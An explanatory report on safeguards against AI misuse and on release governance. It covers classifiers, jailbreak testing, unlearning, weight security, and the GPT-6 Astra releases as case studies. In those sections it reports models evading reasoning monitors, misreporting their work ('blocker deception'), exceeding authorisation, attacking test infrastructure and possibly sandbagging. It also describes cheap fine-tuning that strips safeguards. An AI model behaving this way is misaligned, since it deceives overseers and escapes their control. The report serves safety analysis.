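Unlearning methods are meant to suppress the knowledge itself. In circuit breaking, one such method, developers train a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing while ordinary text does not. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the model. It also stopped models from using hazardous documents that the researchers supplied, which filtering did not. The two methods therefore worked better together, although no combination withstood both further training and supplied documents.

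Neither refusal training nor unlearning lasts long once other people have the weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost ability at negligible cost. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company that adapted an open-weight model to answer customers' questions could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

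Filtering and unlearning take knowledge away from legitimate researchers as well. To avoid this, a developer can confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models to get the same result.

### The same safeguard in biological models

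Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones. Most of these models are small, and their developers often publish the weights. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training as a safeguard, but nobody had measured how long it would take to undo that safeguard.

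Maiwald and colleagues, a team from AISI and several research groups, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. They scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

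Filtering was therefore selective, and it removed more from larger models because they would otherwise have learned more. Its effect also varied by viral family, and it changed very little for some. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so filtering had the most to remove.

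Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79. At the same prices, it would cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters and about $14 for one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but these amounts are far too small to deter anyone with funding.

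The study has two important limits. The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes could be due to chance. They also measured the models' skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to translate that skill into a risk of harm.

The loss of skill also offers less protection than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents can now do the fine-tuning, so an attacker needs less expertise. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that excluded knowledge can return quickly in some cases.

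More encouragingly, the models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family, and learned little about it from data on other families. If laboratories restricted access to new data on the most dangerous pathogens, training a model to work with them would be harder, though this would do little about the sequences that are already public.

### Classifiers that stop an answer

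Classifiers around a model can check every request and answer. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier read the user's request and a second read the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop the answer partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. When a new threat appeared, the company could change the list and generate new examples.

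This first system added 23% to the cost of computing and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor that works in two stages:

1. A linear probe, which is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, scores the exchange as the model writes. It adds almost no cost because the model produces this activity anyway. It averages its scores over recent tokens, so a single alarming word doesn't set it off.
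2. If the score passes a set level, a classifier built from a small language model reads the request and the answer together. The system combines both scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

An oversensitive probe is acceptable because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

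Anthropic paid outside testers to attack this system and three earlier designs. The company counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as well as one from an unprotected model.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
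|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the first design still added 23% to the compute needed to run a model, the last design would add less than 1%.

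The evidence that the last design is stronger is less convincing than the table suggests, because testers made fewer attempts on it. If the first and last designs were equally strong, and the 14 vulnerabilities had fallen at random across their 893,000 combined attempts, the last design would have had at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the bounties and the questions between rounds.

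A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses one exchange in 2,000. If misuse is as rare as in the earlier monitoring example, at least 98% of the conversations it stops will be harmless. However, a blocked answer is a much smaller penalty than a ban.

### Measuring the strength of a safeguard

Testers usually measure a safeguard by how much work it takes to defeat. They record how many hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak, or offer bounties and count the submissions. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design in the table without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

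A result like this sets only a rough lower limit on the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. If testers find them at a steady rate, 1,736 hours of testing without finding one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. Ten equally skilled people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half.

The result also depends on who is looking for jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two external classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty attracts people who think the reward is worth their time, while a state or a determined group may be willing to spend far more.

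AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which covers the institute's December 2025 report. Jailbreaks had become harder to find over two years, but safeguards varied widely in strength, mostly depending on how much effort the company had put into them. In February 2026, AISI announced that an automated technique could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

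The tests behind these figures differed too much to show that Anthropic's classifiers are hundreds of times stronger than OpenAI's. One test concerned weapons and the other hacking, where harmful requests are much harder to separate from legitimate ones. AISI's team also does this work professionally. A fair comparison would need the same testers, questions and rules for both companies.

AISI shares the weaknesses it finds with developers, who try to fix them before anyone else uses them. It therefore matters how quickly developers fix weaknesses, as well as how long it takes to break the safeguards the first time. A single figure in hours doesn't include the speed of repair.

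### Why layers can fail together

Since testers eventually defeat most safeguards, developers combine several. Consider a system with three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

In practice, an attacker who can disguise a request well enough to get past one layer is more likely to get past the next. Suppose that 5% of attempts come from skilled attackers, who beat each layer 80% of the time. To keep each layer's overall miss rate at 10%, the other attempts must get past it about 6.3% of the time. The share that gets through is then:

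0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

Each layer performs as well as before when tested alone, but 26 times as many attempts succeed. This table shows the effect of adding a fourth layer of the same kind.

| How the layers fail | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Skilled attackers tend to beat all of them | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| All miss exactly the same attempts | 10% | 10% |

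In the second row, the fourth layer stops only about a fifth of the attempts that get past the first three. A fourth layer that also missed 10%, but for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill with prompts, would reduce the total from 2.6% to about 0.26%. Developers therefore gain more from adding a different kind of safeguard than from adding another of the same kind.

Cunningham and colleagues saw this in their classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and cost less.

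Attackers can also try many times. With a 0.1% chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%. Account monitoring therefore makes the other safeguards more effective, even if it doesn't catch attackers on their first attempt.

The most independent safeguards may lie outside the AI system. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, a research organisation, thinks no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to develop weapons. RAND recommends restricting access, screening precursors (the materials a weapon requires), detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. A supplier's check on an order for dangerous material, for example, doesn't depend on whether the buyer fooled an AI system's classifier.

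### Different access for different users

An identity check differs from a classifier because it depends on who is asking. Developers can give the public a version of a model with strong safeguards and let vetted users do more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such trusted access programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Tiered access helps most when the text of a request doesn't show whether its purpose is good or bad. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose it for biological tools too. They point out that managed access also gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

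In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced.

OpenAI divided access more finely when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company planned to use a programme called Daybreak to widen access to the model and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards.

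In both cases, the hope is that defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as capable. This head start helps only if defenders make the repairs, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that a company has found but not fixed. Organisations without access benefit when someone repairs software they also use, but they can't use the model to examine their own systems. A small hospital may need access more than a large bank does, but be much less likely to get it.

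Access to models can also support defensive research in biology. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab trusted access to models, along with up to £200 million in computing, credits and support, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

Identity checks fail when someone shares or resells an account, as the chikungunya case showed. Thieves also have more to gain from stealing a trusted account than an ordinary one, so developers have reason to keep monitoring users they have vetted.

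### Can an agent rebuild a restricted tool?

Restricting access to a tool works only if outsiders can't easily build their own version. Some developers of biological tools publish a paper about their method but keep the code and weights private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three tools from such papers.

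Each agent received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper, but had no internet access. The researchers tested four agents, giving each three attempts at every combination of tool and text, for 72 attempts in all. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one measure. The table shows the range of the agents' average scores when they had the full paper, and the average cost of an attempt.

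| Tool | Complexity | Average scores | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private tool for designing molecules | Lowest | 99% to 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Middle | 77% to 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Highest | 0% to 23%, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol | $31 |

GPT-5.6 Sol built a table for looking up known protein structures instead of a tool that designs new ones, so its average of almost 100% only appeared to match RFdiffusion3. The researchers did not count any attempt on RFdiffusion3 as a clear success.

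A score above 100% doesn't necessarily mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agents concentrated on one measure, while the original developers had to make a tool that was useful in other ways. ProteinMPNN's code is also public, and the researchers saw signs of memorised details in 17 of the 24 attempts at it. Memorised code can't explain the result for the private tool, because its code was never published, but the agents may have seen its paper during training.

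The agents' failure on RFdiffusion3 is only mildly reassuring, because the original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limits. The agents may have lacked time and computing power more than skill.

So keeping the code of simpler tools private offers little protection. But the researchers gave the agents the training data, which an outsider would have to find and prepare. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore see controls on data as a promising way to reduce misuse, as Maiwald and colleagues do.

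The general-purpose models that power coding agents can also provide some protection by refusing requests. The researchers tried to include Claude Fable 5 but ran into refusals. Someone could still use another model, since the open-weight Kimi K3 attempted every task and averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN with the full paper. Specialised tools rarely have their own safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models.

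### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or monitoring, and can fine-tune away its refusals. These safeguards therefore depend on the developer keeping the weights secure.

Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by encrypting them in storage, limiting which people and programs can read them, and requiring a second person to approve any transfer. Because the files are so large, developers can also slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The slower connection could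 still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers every second, because text is compact.

A limit on traffic doesn't stop an employee who carries the weights out on a storage device, or an intruder who first gains enough control to remove the limit. The weights could also get out through the developer's own agents, as OpenAI's internal problems before the Hugging Face break-in suggest. A company that lets agents maintain its systems therefore has to protect the weights from them as well as from people.

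A developer can fix a jailbreak within days, but it can't retrieve stolen model weights.

### What open release removes

When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can legally get the same access as that thief. The table shows what is left of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | When other people have the weights |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Works until someone trains the model on the missing data |
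| Refusal training and unlearning | A few hundred steps of training can remove them |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Access tiers | Have no effect |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can't see use or stop it |
| Later repairs | Reach only users who choose to install them |

Open-weight models also limit how long access restrictions on closed models remain useful. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at its cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

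If this gap holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar. Whether that is enough depends on how fast they repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 25% will be left after four months and 9% after seven. If that takes them six months, 63% will be left after four months and 45% after seven. Many organisations are slow to install repairs, so the second case may describe them better.

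The gap is an average over past models and tasks, and a particular ability could take longer to spread. In the joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the newer Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed US models.

The case for openness is still strong for most models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that open weights make AI more transparent, support research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Their own study illustrates the research benefit, because it involved training and tampering with models in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. They also published their models so that others could continue the work. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone. Defenders who don't qualify for a trusted access programme can use one too, and no company can later take it away from them.

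These benefits come from a model's general usefulness, while the severe risks come from a few capabilities. Openness is therefore easiest to defend when good tests show that a model is well below the dangerous thresholds. If a model exceeds them, its developer could publish a filtered version and keep an unfiltered one for vetted users. Experiments so far suggest that filtering is selective enough for this, because it removes hazardous knowledge and leaves most other abilities intact. But the public version would have to stay safe after someone retrained it, and retraining the models researchers have tested cost less than $100.

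## Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given what it knows about the model's abilities, safeguards and monitoring. A safety case is a written argument for that judgement, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases were first used in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply them to advanced AI, said that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

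Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on the context. The same model can be safe enough to release to 200 vetted security firms but too dangerous to offer as a free download.

### A short safety case for cyber misuse

Suppose the developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, wants to defend the claim that releasing Heron to the public with its current safeguards will not significantly increase the risk of a severe cyberattack. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

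While Heron is weak, its developer can argue that it cannot cause the harm. Once Heron breaks into the simulated company network, that argument fails, and the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will stop people from using this ability.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Heron can't complete the attacks in the threat model | It fails on cyber ranges that are easier than real networks | One success |
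| Inability | The tests brought out Heron's full ability | Large token budgets, good tools, transcripts without refusals or technical faults | Higher scores on a larger budget |
| Inability | Heron did not hide its ability | Tests for sandbagging | Signs of deliberate failure |
| Safeguards | Heron and its classifiers block nearly all requests for serious attacks | Red teaming by skilled outsiders | A universal jailbreak |
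| Safeguards | The developer stops persistent attackers before they succeed | Test accounts that imitate attackers | Misuse that victims discover first |
| Safeguards | Only suitable people get the less restricted version | Identity checks and monitoring of vetted accounts | A stolen or resold account |
| Safeguards | Nobody can steal the weights | Attempts by a hired team to steal them | A successful theft |

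All the claims in an argument have to hold. If Heron could be hiding its ability, for example, its failures on the ranges prove little.

The inability argument is simpler because it doesn't depend on who uses the model. The safeguards argument needs constant maintenance because a new jailbreak can invalidate a previously sound case. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about audits in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, where they say that assurance about access controls or a company's chain of command lasts longer than assurance about a model's behaviour, which goes out of date quickly as attack techniques improve.

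### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly rules out deploying a model at the High capability level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it requires such safeguards during development too. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

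On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was cautious in that it stopped relying on the inability argument without waiting for proof that the model was capable. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever it was used as an agent, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

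These measures delayed training and raised computing costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

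Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release.

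OpenAI's case covered both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Against malicious users, the company relied on refusals, classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This part of the case therefore depends heavily on the classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts.

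OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

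On AISI's simulated supply-chain test, however, Astra did worse than Sol and, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), worse than the older GPT-5.5. AISI published its results after the release. They don't strictly contradict OpenAI's, since the two tests tempted models in different ways and AISI's rates partly reflect skill. But OpenAI had based its test on an incident that it had spent weeks trying not to repeat, and a model could learn to avoid that kind of shortcut and still take others. AISI's result is therefore good reason to doubt that Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test would carry over to new situations.

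OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in monitoring, its second line of defence. Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was less inclined to misbehave, but monitoring is partly a safeguard in case those tests are wrong.

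OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version helps with defensive work such as code review but refuses to write demonstration attacks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*.

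OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of release, so the public had no time to examine the full evidence beforehand. The US government did have an opportunity to do so. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that Astra went through the White House's voluntary review and that officials asked for no changes to its safety measures, but his statement doesn't indicate how thorough the review was.

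### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was not always honest about what it had done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

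Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and not giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at persisting when it ran into difficulties, and OpenAI may have made it too persistent.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of its propensities, but the company's published thresholds concern capabilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the framework where "the bar" was or how far the model fell short. The decision is also weaker evidence of restraint because OpenAI had commercial reasons to make it. A model that misreports its work is a poor product, and OpenAI already had a month-old flagship to sell. It would be more informative to see what the company does with a model that customers want but its safety staff distrust.

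### How OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and a fault OpenAI calls "blocker deception". Zvi quotes the card's main conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

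The evidence about its behaviour was mixed:

- It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.
- Its resistance to jailbreaks had declined, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.
- It showed more signs of recognising tests.
- It was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, in some tests.

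OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter containment for internal training and testing. It gave only a small, separately approved group access to the version that refuses the fewest cyber requests.

The first finding is awkward because dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have had a much milder form of the problem, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough to pass or the company became more tolerant.

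External testers also disagreed about the model. OpenAI's basic biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while two outside evaluators reported different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. In cybersecurity, Irregular saw no progress since GPT-6 Astra, but AISI later found that the new version solved AISI's hardest cyber range in far less time. Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 recognised some of the biology tests and deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. This is speculation, and the testers may have measured different skills. Still, OpenAI's case for keeping the model below Critical in biology relies on the model lacking dangerous capabilities, so even a moderate chance of sandbagging weakens it.

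### Moving the checks from release to training

A release decision cannot prevent harm that occurs while a developer is building the model, such as the Hugging Face break-in or a theft of weights. A subtler danger, which OpenAI describes in the GPT-6.2 card, is that a model with strong research skills could alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about experiments, corrupting the evidence the company relies on for later models' safety cases.

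On 28 September, the day it announced it was holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Two weeks later, AISI gave its own view of the challenges facing frontier developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.

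A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model keeps changing. Evidence about its behaviour on the first day may not hold after a month of training that rewards success. The developer therefore has to rely on containment and monitoring at first, and repeat its tests as training continues.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before customers get it. The model has no live internet access during training, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses. As OpenAI learns more about a model's alignment, it gives the model more access and relies less on containment. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear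 whether the group reviews all of them.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A training case is only useful if the developer stops when the case fails, and stopping alone can put it at a disadvantage. METR found in December 2025 that eight of 12 published safety policies, including Anthropic's, contained conditions for halting development. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now makes no promise to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

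Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on disclosure than earlier versions did. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes the protections it plans to develop. The policy also separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful rivals would determine how fast the field moves and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Critics answer that the pledge was meant for situations in which rivals do not pause. They point out that competitors are usually close behind, so the new condition lets Anthropic continue in most cases where pausing would put it at a disadvantage. They also argue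 that dropping a promise once it becomes inconvenient gives people less reason to trust the next one.

OpenAI's experience partly supports the critics, because the company paused training more than once in 2026 and still released two flagship models within 11 weeks. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the autumn pause as brief, and OpenAI could end it by cutting off internet access. Anthropic's argument is much stronger when a pause has to last until somebody solves a hard alignment problem, which could take years.

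Both companies now favour shared rules, which would reduce the disadvantage of stopping. Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on AI abilities that would require developers to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, although OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing. Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra and again, in some tests, with GPT-6.2, so a strict version of this check could soon constrain OpenAI itself.

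### Who checks the developer's judgement

In all of these decisions, the company that wanted to sell the model also judged whether it was safe. Outsiders can check that judgement under three arrangements, some much stronger than others.

The European Union's rules are the strongest. Under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define in advance which risks they will accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if its risks are acceptable. They report their reasoning and evidence to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary with sensitive details removed. Gomez and colleagues point out that signatories must also assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

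The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is legally binding. The AI Office can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

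These powers are more useful once a model is on the market than during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under European and Californian law, applies to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and then only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of control. A company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring and fix faults, hires an independent auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate properly, which does not establish that the model is safe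 enough, since a classifier can work as designed and still miss a dangerous attack.

Unfavorable audit findings under the Accord go to the board committee, whose members can press the company to act. The signatories' commitments are not legally binding, so a company that ignored the findings would be breaking a promise to the president without breaking the law. The Accord mentions legislation only as something that may make sense "over time".

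Illinois's SB 315 makes safety audits a legal duty, so a developer there can't avoid one by withdrawing from a voluntary agreement. The audit's value will depend on how much the auditor can examine and whether anyone has to act on the result. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified one. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes independent third-party evaluation.

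Auditors also have to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so an annual audit focused on one model's test results could be out of date before it was finished. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules. Once a year, an auditor could examine who has the power to stop a release and whether anyone has overruled them, but they would need to check the tests and safeguards much more often.

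## Why governments wanted to do this together

California, Illinois, the White House and the European Union each have their own arrangements for overseeing developers. Governments had agreed at Bletchley that many AI risks were "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation".

The fact that AI is international is not enough to justify joint work. A risk can threaten every country even though one government, usually that of the country where the developer is based, is in the best position to reduce it.

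### What the governments agreed to share

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. They also agreed to develop "respective risk-based policies", which might differ with each country's circumstances and laws. The Declaration places test metrics and tools under these national policies, although a common understanding of risk would depend on them. Its request to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities did not create a joint programme either.

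Governments still favour working together on risk assessment while leaving each state to choose how it oversees models. At a meeting convened by the French president on 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies backed independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

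A smaller group had gone further on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, covers ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model "will be deployed", and to work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards.

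The qualifications leave a host country a lot of freedom. It would follow its own law, work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and share results only where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". It could withhold almost everything and still claim to have met its commitment. The UK government wrote in its summary of the summit that countries had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. That goes further than the statement, which would allow a private firm to do the tests.

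China signed the declaration, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the summit's roundtables. But China and 17 other signatories, including India, Brazil and Kenya, are not among the participants in the testing statement. The participants therefore made no arrangement for testing Chinese models or for telling China what they learned about American ones. The phrase "aligned interests" suggests that they wanted to share sensitive results only with friendly governments, though the statement doesn't identify the countries left out or give a reason.

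### Harm crosses borders

The UK government's summary of the roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), notes that companies can quickly deploy a system outside the country where they made it. Attackers can also reach foreign targets. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. An OpenAI agent also entered Australia's Medicare portal.

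This gives other countries a stake in how the host supervises its developers, but it doesn't show that they have to help. If the United States made OpenAI fix a fault, Australians would benefit without doing anything. But the host may not have enough reason to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, of which only $6 million would fall on the host. A government that counted only its own losses would not require the safeguard, even though the world would gain $20 million overall. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for companies, which have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to them.

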